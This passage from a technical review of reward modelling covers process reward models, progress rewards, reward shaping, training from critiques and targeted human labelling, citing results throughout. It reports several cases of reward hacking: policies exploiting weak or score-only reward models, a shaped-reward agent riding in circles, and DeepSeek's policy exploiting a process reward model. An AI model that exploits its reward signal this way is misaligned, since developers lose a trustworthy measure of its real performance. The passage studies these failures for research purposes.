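5. A process reward model learns to predict the labels.

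The table applies this to the ten-step solution, with eight completions from each point. The numbers are invented.

| Point in the solution | Completions that succeed | Soft label | Hard label | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 of 8 | – | – | – |
| Step 1 | 4 of 8 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Step 2 | 4 of 8 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Step 3 | 5 of 8 | 0.625 | 1 | +0.125 |
| Step 4 | 5 of 8 | 0.625 | 1 | 0 |
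| Step 5 | 6 of 8 | 0.75 | 1 | +0.125 |
| Step 6 | 6 of 8 | 0.75 | 1 | 0 |
| Step 7 | 1 of 8 | 0.125 | 1 | −0.625 |
| Step 8 | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 | −0.125 |
| Step 9 | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Step 10 | wrong answer | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The success rate falls sharply at step 7, which locates the mistake without anyone reading the solution. The hard label misses it because one completion recovered from the error. Wang and colleagues found the same weakness when they labelled 160 steps by hand. Hard labels were right 86% of the time with four completions per step, but they became less accurate with more completions, while soft labels kept improving. Reward models trained on either kind performed about equally well.

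Eight completions also give a noisy estimate. A measured success rate of 75% has a standard error of about 15 percentage points, so the small rises at steps 3 and 5 could be chance, but the fall at step 7 is too large to be chance. A process reward model averages out much of this noise because it learns from many solutions, here about 440,000.

The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train two 7-billion-parameter models that had already been finetuned on a public maths dataset. The table compares rewarding every step with giving a single reward at the end, and with further finetuning on the models' own correct solutions. GSM8K contains school word problems and MATH contains harder competition problems.

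| Training | Llama 2, GSM8K | Llama 2, MATH | Mistral, GSM8K | Mistral, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 66.6% | 19.2% | 77.9% | 28.6% |
| Finetuned on own correct solutions | 68.5% | 19.9% | 79.0% | 29.9% |
| Reward model, one score at the end | 70.8% | 20.8% | 81.8% | 31.3% |
| Reward model, a score for each step | 73.2% | 21.6% | 84.1% | 33.0% |

Both reward models did better than imitation in every column, but the starting dataset already included similar solutions, so further imitation had less to add. Scoring each step improved on the ordinary reward model by 0.8 to 2.4 points.

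The process reward model also became less useful as the policy improved. Before reinforcement learning, using it to choose among 256 of Mistral's solutions to each competition problem gave 37.3% accuracy, compared with 35.1% for a majority vote. Afterwards, the reward model reached 41.1% and the vote 42.3%. Wang and colleagues think the original reward model was too weak to supervise the stronger policy.

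### Rewarding progress

The success rate after a step is a poor reward for that step. In the example, step 6 would earn 0.75 even though it changed nothing, because the earlier steps had already made success likely. A policy could earn 0.75 repeatedly by adding steps that restate the problem.

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, reward the change in the success rate instead. If $Q(s_h, a_h)$ is the probability of eventual success after taking step $a_h$ from the partial solution $s_h$, the reward is

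$$A(s_h, a_h) = Q(s_h, a_h) - Q(s_{h-1}, a_{h-1})$$

which reinforcement learning researchers call the advantage of the step. These are the values in the last column of the table. Step 6 earns nothing, step 7 loses 0.625, and steps 3 and 5 earn a little even though the solution fails. Rewarding useful steps in failed attempts encourages the policy to build on them in later ones.

The success rate depends on which model finishes the solutions. Setlur and colleagues show that using the policy itself adds nothing in principle, because standard reinforcement learning already estimates the policy's own advantages. Adding them again leads to the same update as using the outcome reward alone. They therefore use a different policy, which they call the prover, to finish the solutions.

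A very weak prover fails whichever step it starts from, and a very strong one succeeds from any step, so in both cases the chance of success barely changes from one step to the next. A useful prover succeeds after the policy's good steps and fails after its bad ones. One option is best-of-K, which samples K completions from the policy and keeps the best. If the policy succeeds with probability $p$, best-of-K succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^K$, assuming it can recognise a correct answer.

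If a good step on a hard problem raises $p$ from 5% to 10%, the best-of-4 prover's success rate rises from 19% to 34%. That increase is three times as large, so it is easier to detect. On an easier problem where $p$ rises from 50% to 75%, the same prover's success rate rises only from 94% to nearly 100%, so a 25-point gain shrinks to about 6 points and is harder to detect.

The reinforcement learning experiments used policies with 2 and 9 billion parameters and finetuned provers of the same two sizes. Adding progress rewards to the outcome reward raised accuracy on competition problems by more than 7 percentage points. The policies also matched the accuracy of outcome-only training in about a sixth as many training iterations, though this comparison doesn't count the completions needed to train the process reward model.

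The 2-billion-parameter prover worked best for both policies, so developers without a stronger model can still get useful step rewards. Setlur and colleagues put the gain from earlier automated process rewards at only 1 to 2%.

### Extra rewards that keep the same goal

Adding a reward can change what the policy learns to do. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) identifies which additions are safe. In a lecture on the paper, Klassen (2016) illustrates the problem with a bicycle that loses 1 point for every move and gets 100 points for reaching a goal. To speed up learning, a designer adds 3 points for each move towards the goal. Moving forward now earns 2 points and moving back loses 1, so the bicycle can go back and forth forever, gaining 1 point each round trip. In experiments from 1998, an agent rewarded for riding towards a goal, but not penalised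 for riding away, learned to ride in circles.

The remedy is to give every state $s$ a potential $\Phi(s)$, a number for how promising it is, and to add only the difference between successive potentials:

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. If moving forward raises the potential by 3, moving back lowers it by 3. A forward move then earns 2 points and a backward move loses 4, so going back and forth loses 2.

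To see why this works in general, set $\gamma$ to 1 and add up the extra rewards over an attempt. Every intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, which leaves

$$\Phi(\text{end}) - \Phi(\text{start})$$

If the potential at the end is always zero, the extra rewards for every attempt at a problem add up to the same total, $-\Phi(\text{start})$, whatever the policy does in between. They therefore can't change which policy is best, but they can help the policy learn sooner which steps are useful. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added reward can make a worse policy look best in some tasks.

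In the ten-step example, the potential is the success rate. It starts at 0.5 and ends at 0 for a wrong answer or 1 for a right one, so the changes add up to −0.5 or +0.5. The final potential isn't always zero, but the ranking stays the same because the changes add up to the outcome reward minus 0.5. Including the outcome reward itself, a success totals 1.5 and a failure −0.5.

The theorem concerns the total change, so it doesn't strictly cover Setlur and colleagues' algorithm, which credits each step with its own change and ignores the later changes it leads to. Other applications to language models also lose part of the guarantee. *TACO* (2026), a method for training models to use tools, rewards the difference in potential between two points in an attempt. It estimates the potential at each point by having the model answer from there and scoring the answer. Because these estimates are approximate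 and GRPO rescales them within each group, the paper presents the theorem as a supporting argument, not a guarantee.

Updating the reward model during training complicates this. *Length Value Model* (2026), which covers predicting how much text a model has left to write, notes that the standard guarantee doesn't apply directly when the potential changes along with the policy. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) cites an extension that allows changing potentials. The extra rewards still cancel if training computes each state's potential once, when the policy reaches it, and uses that value in the rewards for both the step into the state and the step out of it.

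Simple bonuses don't have this protection. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that a bonus repeated at every step can favour longer attempts or delay the finish. If the research group gave its policy 0.1 points for every sensible sentence in a plan, the policy would probably learn to write long plans.

### Using the wrong answers

*RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning* (Setlur, Garg and colleagues, 2024) makes the most direct comparison between imitating synthetic solutions and learning from step-level credit. GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote new maths problems modelled on GSM8K and MATH, along with solutions. The researchers treated those answers as correct, so they could use the synthetic data both as demonstrations and to check other attempts.

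They first finetuned 7-billion-parameter models on the strong models' solutions. The error rate after training on $D$ examples was roughly proportional to $D^{-0.15}$ on GSM8K and $D^{-0.05}$ on MATH, so doubling the data removed about 10% of the remaining errors on the school problems and 3% on the competition problems.

They then had each finetuned model solve the same problems, kept up to four correct solutions to each, and finetuned the original model on those. This worked as well as doubling the amount of data from the strong models. Even with one solution per problem, training on the model's own solutions beat training on GPT-4's and Gemini's by more than 1 percentage point. The model's own solutions resembled what the original model would have written, which made them easier to learn from without memorising.

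Adding more of these solutions to a fixed set of problems eventually stopped helping, and on GSM8K it raised the error rate. The program checked only the final answer, so it also accepted solutions with pointless or mistaken steps. In one, a girl has half of the $100 she needs. The model doubles 100 to get 200, doesn't use the result, then halves 100 to get 50 and reaches the right answer. A model that imitates this solution also learns the unnecessary step. When the researchers inserted more such steps, finetuning made the model worse than it had been before.

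Wrong solutions helped correct this. The researchers sampled incorrect solutions from the finetuned model and used completions to estimate the success rate after each step. They cut each solution off at the first step where the rate was lowest, then paired it with a correct solution, which they marked as the better one. DPO on these pairs worked as well as finetuning on eight times as much of the strong models' data.

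Ordinary DPO on whole correct and incorrect solutions didn't improve on the finetuned model, so the benefit came from locating the mistakes. The researchers also prove that, for a suitable choice of pairs, DPO on steps has the same optimum as a form of reinforcement learning that weights each step by its advantage.

Finetuning improves so slowly with more data that, by the fitted curves, eight times as much would remove only about 27% of the remaining errors on GSM8K and 10% on MATH. A 60% error rate on MATH would fall to about 54%. The method can also fail if the model has memorised a pointless step and still gets the right answer, because the completions make that step look useful and training reinforces it. The researchers found no benefit on a simple path-finding task when they started from an overtrained model.

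This supports using synthetic data to judge the policy's attempts instead of only training the policy to imitate the data. But the experiment had no separate reward model, and it relied on final answers that a program could compare.

### Why many developers use only the final score

Despite these gains, process reward models haven't become standard. DeepSeek's 2025 report on its reasoning model R1 listed them among the company's unsuccessful attempts. Steps in general reasoning were hard to define and hard to check for correctness, and the policy learned to exploit the reward model. DeepSeek trained R1's reasoning mainly with rules that checked final answers. In 2026, Hübotter and colleagues still described a single outcome reward per attempt as the usual approach for tasks with automatic checks.

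DeepSeek's experience is compatible with the six-fold speed-up in *Rewarding Progress*. When a program can check answers with very little compute, developers can sample more attempts and assign credit to steps by averaging over the results. They also avoid training a second model that the policy might exploit. Better credit assignment is more useful when attempts take a lot of compute or rarely succeed, as is often the case in long tasks.

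Developers can also have a general-purpose model score the steps without step labels. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) uses the probabilities the model assigns to every possible score, not just the one it would write, so the scores can reflect small differences between steps. The paper reports that these scores let policies learn from fewer samples in robotics and mathematical reasoning.

### Planting failures for a robot

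A simulator can provide step labels directly, because developers can cause a failure at a known moment. Fang, Dong and colleagues (2026) did this in *DenseReward* for a robot arm that moves objects. They divided each task into reaching, grasping, lifting, moving and placing, and then caused failures at particular stages. They made the arm miss by shifting the point where the gripper closes, collide by turning off collision avoidance, and drop objects by rotating the gripper during transport. Each moment got a progress score between 0 and 1, which rose until the failure and then fell.

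Together with recordings from other sources, this produced about 27,000 successful and failed episodes. The researchers used them to train a 4-billion-parameter reward model that reads the instruction and recent camera images. Its average error on held-out episodes was 0.08, compared with 0.23 for the best earlier reward model. Part of that advantage is unsurprising, since the held-out episodes were scored the same way as the training data. On recordings of real robots, the error was 0.26. Leaving the failures out of training raised the overall error from 0.08 to 0.13.

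Fang and colleagues then used the scores to train a real robot, with around 20 practice attempts on one task and 10 on another. The robot succeeded at stacking cups 80% of the time, compared with 60% without the scores, and at putting a ball in a basket 70% of the time, compared with 40%. They tested each policy only ten times, so these differences of two and three successes could be chance. In simulation, adding the scores gave results similar to or better than those from the success signal alone.

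The robot's reward used the progress score itself rather than the change in that score, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. But each action also subtracted 1 point and the score never exceeded 1, so the robot couldn't increase its total reward by waiting near the goal.

If the research group had the strong model insert flaws into sound plans, the group would know which version of each plan was worse and where each flaw was.

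### Turning written feedback into credit

Hübotter and colleagues assign credit without a reward model. Many tasks return text as well as a score, such as an error message naming the line where a program crashed. Their method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), uses this text as follows:

1. The policy writes an attempt and receives feedback on it.
2. The same model processes the attempt again, this time with the feedback in its prompt, and recomputes the probability of each token.
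3. Training moves the policy's probabilities without the feedback towards those it has with the feedback.

For a token $y_t$ in an attempt at problem $x$ with feedback $f$, the credit is

$$A_t = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, f, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

In one of the paper's examples, the policy writes a function that lists the numbers from 1 to n, and the feedback is that the list shouldn't include n. The mistake is the "+ 1" at the end of the range. If the feedback lowers the probability of that token from 0.9 to 0.1, the token's credit is $\ln(0.1/0.9)$, or about −2.2. Tokens whose probability doesn't change get zero. The method resembles on-policy distillation, except that the teacher is the policy itself with more information.

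On 131 programming contest problems, an 8-billion-parameter model started at 27.9% accuracy. GRPO raised this to 41.2%. SDPO raised it to 48.8% and matched GRPO's final result with a quarter as many attempts. Finetuning the model on successful solutions it wrote after reading the same feedback reached only 42.7% and required twice as many generated solutions, so correcting the policy's own attempts worked better than imitating improved ones.

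Both the text and the token-level credit contributed to SDPO's advantage over GRPO. When the researchers gave every token in an attempt the attempt's average credit, SDPO still did better than GRPO, but by a smaller margin.

SDPO can also learn before the policy has solved a problem, when an outcome reward would give no signal. On nine problems that the starting model almost never solved, SDPO found a solution within 2,750 attempts 53% of the time, compared with 42% for repeated sampling.

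The method depends on the model's ability to interpret the feedback. It helped larger models most, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model did worse with it than with GRPO. Misleading feedback would also mislead the policy. Hübotter and colleagues tested only tasks with checkable answers and left open-ended writing for future work.

### What the research group could use

Labelling steps by completion requires a quick way to judge final results. Running eight completions from each of the first nine steps of a ten-step solution produces 72 results, which a program can check in moments. If the output were a research plan, an expert who spent 45 minutes on each result would need 54 hours to check them all. For a month-long research project, the policy would need about 36 months to finish the 72 completions, and a scientist who reviews 20 projects a year would need more than three years to judge them.

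The group would therefore need its ordinary reward model to judge the completions. The step labels would contain the reward model's errors, but they would show where in a plan its score rises and falls. That may not justify the extra computation for a plan of 1,300 tokens. Step labels are easier to justify for a month-long project, but finishing the project dozens of times is impractical, so the group would probably have the reward model score the unfinished work directly.

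SDPO would suit the group if its experts wrote comments as well as choosing the better plan. A comment that the control schools are richer than the treated ones is about particular sentences, and the policy could learn from it without any completions. But without a reward model, each comment would apply only to the plan it was written for, so the group would need a model to write comments on all the other plans.

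## Experiments with few expert judgments

Ye and Benton trained a model to comment on outputs that no expert had read. They counted every expert judgment and measured how much of the benefit of almost unlimited judgments they could get with far fewer, so their experiments come closest to the research group's problem.

### The method

The experiments used two tasks. In one, Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, wrote 1,000-word short stories on 500 suggested topics. In the other, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for AI alignment experiments. Larger Claude models stood in for human experts: Opus 4.1 judged the stories and Opus 4.5 judged the plans. For each output, the expert model wrote a detailed critique, then gave a score out of 100.

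The reward model started as a copy of the policy, so it was much weaker than the expert. The most successful version of the method works like this:

1. The expert judges a large batch of outputs from the untrained policy.
2. The reward model finetunes on these judgments, learning to write the expert's critique and then the score.
3. Reinforcement learning trains the policy against the reward model for a few hundred steps.
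4. The policy writes new outputs, and the expert judges a fresh batch of them.
5. The reward model finetunes on the new judgments, and training continues from the current policy.

To see what the method loses by rationing the expert, Ye and Benton compared it with their baseline of direct training on around 100,000 expert scores. They report the result as the performance gap recovered, a measure borrowed from research on weak-to-strong generalization:

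$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{method's final score} - \text{starting score}}{\text{direct training's final score} - \text{starting score}}$$

Direct training raised the average score by 39 points for stories and 18 points for plans. A method that raises the average score for plans by 7 points therefore recovers 7/18, or 39%, of the gap.

A policy that recovers 100% may still not be as good as it could be. Direct training eventually made the outputs too similar, and the researchers chose by hand when to stop it. The same expert model also supplied the feedback and graded the results, so a policy that learned that model's quirks would score well.

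### What fewer judgments achieved

| Task | Reward model | Expert judgments, compared with direct training | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | Untrained grader | Used only to decide when to stop | 8% |
| Stories | Grader with improved instructions | About 50 times fewer | Up to 35% |
| Stories | Finetuned, smaller budgets | Up to 20 times fewer | About 80% |
| Stories | Finetuned, largest budget | 3 times fewer | 100% |
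| Plans | Untrained grader | Used only to decide when to stop | 39% |
| Plans | Grader with improved instructions | About 30 times fewer | About 35% |
| Plans | Finetuned | 10 times fewer | 100% |

The untrained grader was the policy's starting model, given the same grading instructions as the expert. Its scores agreed with the expert's often enough to be useful at first, but the policy soon learned to exploit it.

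To improve the instructions, a strong model read ten outputs with the expert's critiques and the weak grader's attempts, then wrote a rubric to bring the grader's attempts closer to the expert's critiques. Writing a rubric needed only those ten judgments. Choosing between rubrics took far more, at 800 judged stories or 960 judged plans, and checking for over-optimisation took another 100 judgments every 50 training steps. The story experiment used about 3,000 judgments in all. Most of the benefit came from the first rubric, and for plans the rubrics did no better than the original instructions.

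Finetuning the reward model worked much better but needed more data. The smallest budget for either task began with 3,000 judgments and added 1,500 at each update. With much less than that, finetuning made the Qwen reward model agree with the expert less than before any training. At 45 minutes each, 3,000 judgments would take 2,250 hours, six times what the research group has available.

More judgments didn't always help. Starting with 9,000 story judgments instead of 3,000 still recovered about 80% of the gap, apparently because training became unstable in later rounds. Ye and Benton used the same reinforcement learning settings throughout and suggest that tuning them might have prevented this.

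The experiments included only one or two runs of each method, on two tasks. The differences between methods were larger than the variation between runs, but two runs with the same data could still differ substantially. Opus 4.1 gave the scores in place of human experts. Its scores for the same story varied with a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points, but human experts may also disagree about what makes a story or a plan good.

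### Written feedback and bare scores

In the story task, Ye and Benton also trained a reward model on the expert's scores alone, using as many judgments as the largest budget allowed. The policy began to exploit it within 200 steps. Each update restored the reward model's agreement with the expert, but the agreement then collapsed again. The reward models trained on written feedback held up for much longer.

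A score contains less information than it appears to. Suppose the true quality of the stories varies with a standard deviation of 10 points and the expert's scores have random errors of 4.5 points. If both follow a normal distribution, a score carries about

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\!\left(1 + \frac{10^2}{4.5^2}\right) \approx 1.3 \text{ bits,}$$

or little more than one comparison. A critique can also give the reasons for the score. If an expert gives a plan 40 out of 100 because its sample is too small, a reward model that sees only the 40 could attribute it to anything the low-scoring plans have in common, such as a short methods section. Reinforcement learning would then produce longer methods sections. A reward model trained on the critique learns to look for small samples.

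In another version, the reward model learned from the critiques without the scores and worked just as well. Giving only critiques would suit human experts, who may find it easier to explain what is wrong with a plan than to rate it consistently out of 100.

However, the reward models trained on critiques also wrote out their reasoning before scoring, while the one trained on scores produced a number directly. Writing out the reasoning may have helped regardless of whether the expert supplied critiques or scores. Mahan and colleagues' reasoning model learned only from labels, and it still performed better on unfamiliar problems than ordinary reward models.

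Other evidence on whether reasoning before scoring helps is mixed. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) compares two kinds of value model, which predict how well an attempt will turn out. One writes its assessment and the other outputs only a number. The one that writes had a small advantage on familiar maths problems, and on harder competition problems its error was less than half as large. But *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) reports that language model graders that answer immediately usually lead to better policies than graders that reason first. So reasoning before scoring doesn't reliably protect a reward model, which makes it more likely that the content of the critiques mattered. Settling the question would require using only the expert's scores to train a reward model that reasons, then comparing it with one trained on the critiques.

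Ye and Benton also tried to get more training data from each judgment. They showed the reward model an output along with the expert's critique and had it write its own assessment. They discarded any assessment that mentioned the critique, then trained the reward model to produce the rest without seeing the critique. Each judgment yielded up to three assessments that made the expert's points in the reward model's own words. This recovered about 80% of the gap, the same as training the reward model to reproduce the expert's critiques from the same number of judgments. Training on the critiques took nine passes over the data, while this method took three passes over up to three assessments per judgment. Rewriting therefore seems to be a good substitute for repetition, but it didn't reduce the number of judgments needed in this experiment.

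### Judging the policy's current outputs

Updating the reward model was important. In the story task, Ye and Benton trained a new policy from the beginning with the reward model from each round. The first reward model had learned only from the untrained policy's outputs, and training with it didn't recover the whole gap, whereas training with the second or third, which had also learned from later outputs, was enough to do so. All the reward models agreed with the expert about equally well on the untrained policy's stories, so a test on those stories wouldn't have shown which was best.

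This limits what the group can learn from tests before training. In a small training step, reinforcement learning changes the probability of each output roughly in proportion to its advantage $A$, which is how far the reward model scores it above or below the average for that prompt. The average expert score $R$ should therefore change by about

$$\eta\,\mathbb{E}[R \cdot A]$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the step. Suppose four plans have advantages of 2, 1, −1 and −2, and an expert would score them 60, 40, 50 and 30. The average product is (120 + 40 − 50 − 60)/4 = 12.5. It is positive, so training should help even though the reward model ranks the middle two plans in the wrong order.

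In practice, this calculation usually predicted improvement even when the expert's scores were falling. Ye and Benton suggest this is partly because policies can suddenly become incoherent or start writing far too much, which a calculation based on small steps misses. Accurately measuring how well the reward model agreed with the expert also took around 1,000 judgments.

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) updated their models much more often. They trained a 9-billion-parameter model on a wide range of prompts and updated both the reward model and the policy after every 64 comparisons. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, their best version matched a policy trained in the usual way on 200,000 comparisons of the starting model's responses.

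Frequent updating had previously caused policies to deteriorate suddenly. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small constant to the training signal. If the reward model gives one response an 80% chance of being preferred, that response normally gets a signal of +0.3 and the other gets −0.3. A constant of, for example, 0.05 changes these to +0.35 and −0.25, so training raises the probability of good responses slightly more than it lowers that of bad ones.

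The best version also chose which responses to compare. It attached 100 small scoring networks to the reward model, sampled 16 responses to each prompt, and then got a judgment on the pair the networks disagreed about most. For a prompt to classify a comment as positive or negative, it chose a pair in which one response was "positive" and the other "Neutral". Comparing "Positive" with "Positive sentiment" would have taught the reward model almost nothing.

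Asghari and colleagues also tried updating the policy directly from the comparisons, without a reward model. Their best result this way was somewhat better than the usual method but not competitive with their own method. This supports using a separate reward model when labels are limited, although 20,000 comparisons is 40 times the research group's budget.

The comparisons came from a reward model instead of people. This model was built from the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro, trained on real human feedback, and generated comparisons using the Bradley-Terry formula. The reward model being trained assumes the same formula, so its target may have been easier to learn than real human preferences. The researchers also project that a million comparisons with their method would match a billion with the usual one, but this thousandfold saving is extrapolated from curves fitted to at most 200,000 comparisons.

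### The missing comparison with imitation

Ye and Benton show that a reward model can greatly reduce the number of expert judgments that reinforcement learning needs. None of their experiments trained the policy to imitate anything with the same number of expert judgments, so they didn't test whether finetuning the policy would have needed even fewer.

One such experiment would be easy to run. The expert was a language model, so it could have written several thousand stories for the policy to imitate, using roughly as much compute as judging that many. Human experts couldn't do this as easily, because writing a good plan usually takes much longer than criticising one.

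A fairer comparison would use the critiques for imitation too. A model can revise each output using the expert's comments, and the policy can then be finetuned on the revisions. *Learning from Natural Language Feedback* describes such a method, which needs only a small amount of human-written feedback and has shown promise on summaries and short programs. *Data-Efficient Alignment of Large Language Models with Human Feedback Through Natural Language* finetunes a 40-billion-parameter model on about 1,000 records of written feedback. In *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback*, training on textual feedback matched a standard reinforcement learning algorithm on summaries with a fifth of the training samples. Written feedback can therefore make other training methods efficient too, and part of Ye and Benton's saving may come from the critiques rather than the reward model.

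Some evidence supports the other side. Hübotter and colleagues found that, on programming problems, using feedback to correct the policy's own attempts worked better than finetuning on solutions written after the feedback. But their method had no separate reward model, and nobody has run the equivalent test on stories or research plans.

### Sending people the doubtful labels

Ye and Benton trained their reward models only on the expert's judgments. The research group would have to start with synthetic labels and use its experts to correct them. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, tested a way of doing this with pairs of responses. The name stands for reinforcement learning from targeted human feedback, and the method works as follows:

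1. A general-purpose model, GPT-4o, labels every pair.
2. A reward model trains on those labels.
3. The system sorts the pairs by how strongly the reward model agrees with each label.
4. Where the reward model strongly contradicts a label, the system reverses it automatically. People check the next most doubtful pairs.
5. A new reward model trains on the labels that people checked, each repeated four times, and on the synthetic labels that seem most reliable. The system leaves out many of the doubtful ones.
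6. The process repeats, letting more of the doubtful labels back in as they become more accurate.

A reward model can detect errors in its own training data because it learns the general pattern better than the exceptions. If the strong model usually prefers plans with a control group but once chose a plan without one, the reward model will probably still score the other plan higher. The method is much worse at finding errors that the strong model makes consistently, such as always preferring longer plans, because the reward model learns to make them too. Xu and colleagues therefore have people look at the most reliable-looking pairs, fewer than 0.1% of the data, in case the model has misunderstood the task.

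On conversations with an assistant, GPT-4o's labels were 74.7% accurate. With human labels for 6% of the pairs, the reward model reached 89.6% accuracy. On summaries, accuracy rose from 78.8% to 88.0% with human labels for 7% of the pairs. Correcting the same number of randomly chosen labels improved accuracy much less.

The most useful result for the research group comes from a test that removed parts of the method. The table shows the reward model's accuracy after five rounds, which started from labels produced by a smaller model, GPT-4o mini.

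| Version | Conversations | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first round | 75.0% | 74.7% |
| No human labels | 75.7% | 75.2% |
| Human labels, without repetition or filtering | 75.8% | 76.0% |
| Full method | 87.7% | 83.7% |

Thousands of human corrections made almost no difference when the researchers simply added them to the synthetic data. The corrections helped only when the researchers gave them more weight and removed the doubtful synthetic labels. This may explain why Lee et al. and Banerjee et al. found no benefit from mixing human and synthetic labels.

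Xu and colleagues also used the final reward models to relabel the whole datasets, then trained 3-billion-parameter policies on them with DPO. On conversations, the resulting policy beat a finetuned baseline 58.1% of the time, compared with 49.2% for a policy trained on GPT-4o's labels and 55.7% for one trained entirely on human labels. A language model judged these comparisons, and the experiments didn't include reinforcement learning.

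The accuracy figures need some caution because they measure agreement with altered labels. The original human labels contained many mistakes, so the researchers trained a reward model on them, reversed every label that differed from its prediction (25% for conversations and 20% for summaries), and treated the result as the correct human labels. Policies trained on the new labels did better, which suggests the change probably removed more errors than it added. But it also made the labels easier for another reward model to predict, so an accuracy of 89.6% on them doesn't mean 89.6% agreement with people. The savings are also relative to very large datasets, and even 6% of the conversations is about 9,700 labels and 7% of the summaries is about 6,500.

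### When careful selection helps

Choosing which items to label, known as active learning, often helps less than this. Ye and Benton tried giving the reward model feedback on the outputs it graded least consistently, or on those where it disagreed most with the expert. Neither beat choosing at random. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for DPO with small modern models, although it tests only one selection strategy. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) finds the opposite and recommends choosing the most informative pairs when the labelling budget is small.

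RLTHF's larger gains make sense because it corrects labels that already exist. If the strong model is right 75% of the time, three out of four randomly chosen checks only confirm its label. Checks aimed at probable errors change the data much more often. When an output has no label yet, any judgment adds new information, so choosing carefully which outputs to judge helps less.

Other methods use the same idea. *Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (2025) sends experts the items a model is least certain about and keeps the model's labels for the rest, while limiting the overall error rate. *Targeting Misalignment* asks people about answers on which the policy and the reward model conflict, since both models may have learned too little about them. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* sends uncertain cases to a stronger model instead of a person.

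All these methods need a reliable measure of uncertainty. A reward model that has learned one of the strong model's biases can be confident but wrong, so the group also needs some randomly chosen judgments to find such errors.

### Few good labels and many cheap ones

Mallen and Belrose priced a correct label at $1 and a weak one at 10 cents. With a budget of about $257, the best mix was 90% weak labels, or roughly 135 correct labels and 1,200 weak ones, and it produced a classifier that was 77% accurate.

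Choosing to get correct labels for the questions the model was least sure about raised accuracy to 79%, but the increase was small enough to be due to chance. With a budget of about $1,025, choosing questions this way made no difference.

At low budgets, a cheaper method worked better: putting two example questions and answers in the prompt during finetuning. With $65, this raised accuracy from 70% to 75%. The labels used for finetuning had to be accurate, but the answers in the prompt didn't, probably because they mainly showed the model what the task was.

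These were yes-or-no questions with fixed test sets, and Mallen and Belrose expect tasks that involve generating text or reinforcement learning to be harder. Ye and Benton's results support this. They also put examples of the expert's grading in the reward model's prompt, and with some of these prompts the reward model agreed well with the expert at first. But the policy exploited these prompts even faster than it exploited the rubrics. A method that helps a model answer a fixed set of questions may fail when a policy is trained to find that model's mistakes.

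### Dividing the 500 judgments

The research group can't copy Ye and Benton's best method with 500 judgments. It could have the strong general-purpose model write the first few thousand critiques and use the human experts to correct them. Even at five cents each, 3,000 critiques would cost only $150. No experiment described here tested this exact combination, but one reasonable way to divide the judgments would be:

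| Use | Judgments |
|---|---|
| Correcting the synthetic labels before training | 125 |
| Choosing between reward models | 75 |
| Two checks during training, reused for updates | 150 |
| Final test | 150 |

For each judgment, an expert would compare two plans and write comments explaining the choice. Writing comments takes a little longer, but it is worth the time because the reward model can learn from the expert's reasons as well as the choice.

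**Correcting the labels.** The group would train a first reward model on the strong model's labels, then send the experts mostly pairs where the reward model disagrees with those labels, plus some random pairs. In each round of RLTHF, people checked about 4% of the labels. At that rate, 125 expert judgments would correspond to about 3,000 synthetic labels. If the group used 300,000 synthetic pairs, it would have to repeat each expert label hundreds of times to give that label the same influence, and Xu and colleagues found that even eight repetitions were too many.

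The expert comparisons could also improve the synthetic labels. Liu and colleagues found that language models agreed with human-verified labels more often when their prompts included similar human-labelled pairs. *EnGRICH* (2026) turns human critiques into general criteria and applies them to labelled data that lacks critiques, which improved reward models on seven benchmarks. The group could do the same with its experts' comments, so that a remark about one plan's control group helps the strong model judge thousands of other plans.

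To choose a reward model, the group might compare the strong model's plain grading, its grading with a rubric based on the experts' comments, and a finetuned reward model. With 75 comparisons, the margin of error on each option's accuracy is about 11 percentage points. That is enough data to reject a poor reward model but not to pick the best of 20 similar ones, so the group should test only a few.

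At each check, experts would compare 75 plans from the current policy with plans for the same goals from the previous checkpoint, without knowing which is which. A policy whose plans are better 60% of the time would lose most of the 75 comparisons by chance only about 4% of the time. If the current policy loses, the group should go back to the earlier checkpoint, because Ye and Benton found over-optimisation hard to reverse. Either way, the group can add the comparisons to the reward model's training data, since they cover plans like those the policy now writes.

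The first check should come early. In Ye and Benton's experiments, over-optimisation against the untrained grader began within a few hundred steps. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a policy trained on medical rubrics performed best around step 240, but its training score kept rising long after that. The group can easily save a checkpoint every 50 steps, but it can't tell from two checks exactly which checkpoint was best. Xu and colleagues recommend dividing human labels into about two batches, because smaller batches gave no clear benefit and each batch adds a delay.

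The group should use the last 150 judgments to compare the finished policy with one finetuned directly on the strong model's plans. Ye and Benton's experiments lack this comparison, which would show whether the reward model was worth training. The margin of error would be about 8 points, so if the experts preferred the finished policy's plans 60% of the time, the group could be fairly confident that the reward model helped. A 55% preference could be due to chance.

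## How a reward model trained on synthetic data goes wrong

In Ye and Benton's story task, the policy took less than 200 steps to begin exploiting a reward model trained only on scores. The argument's fourth premise is that developers can optimise a policy against a reward model without the policy exploiting it. Synthetic labels make that harder, and generating more of them doesn't solve the problem.

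### The peak in the true score

According to Goodhart's law, a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied how this happens to reward models. Doing it with people would have taken too many judgments, so they used a reward model in place of the people:

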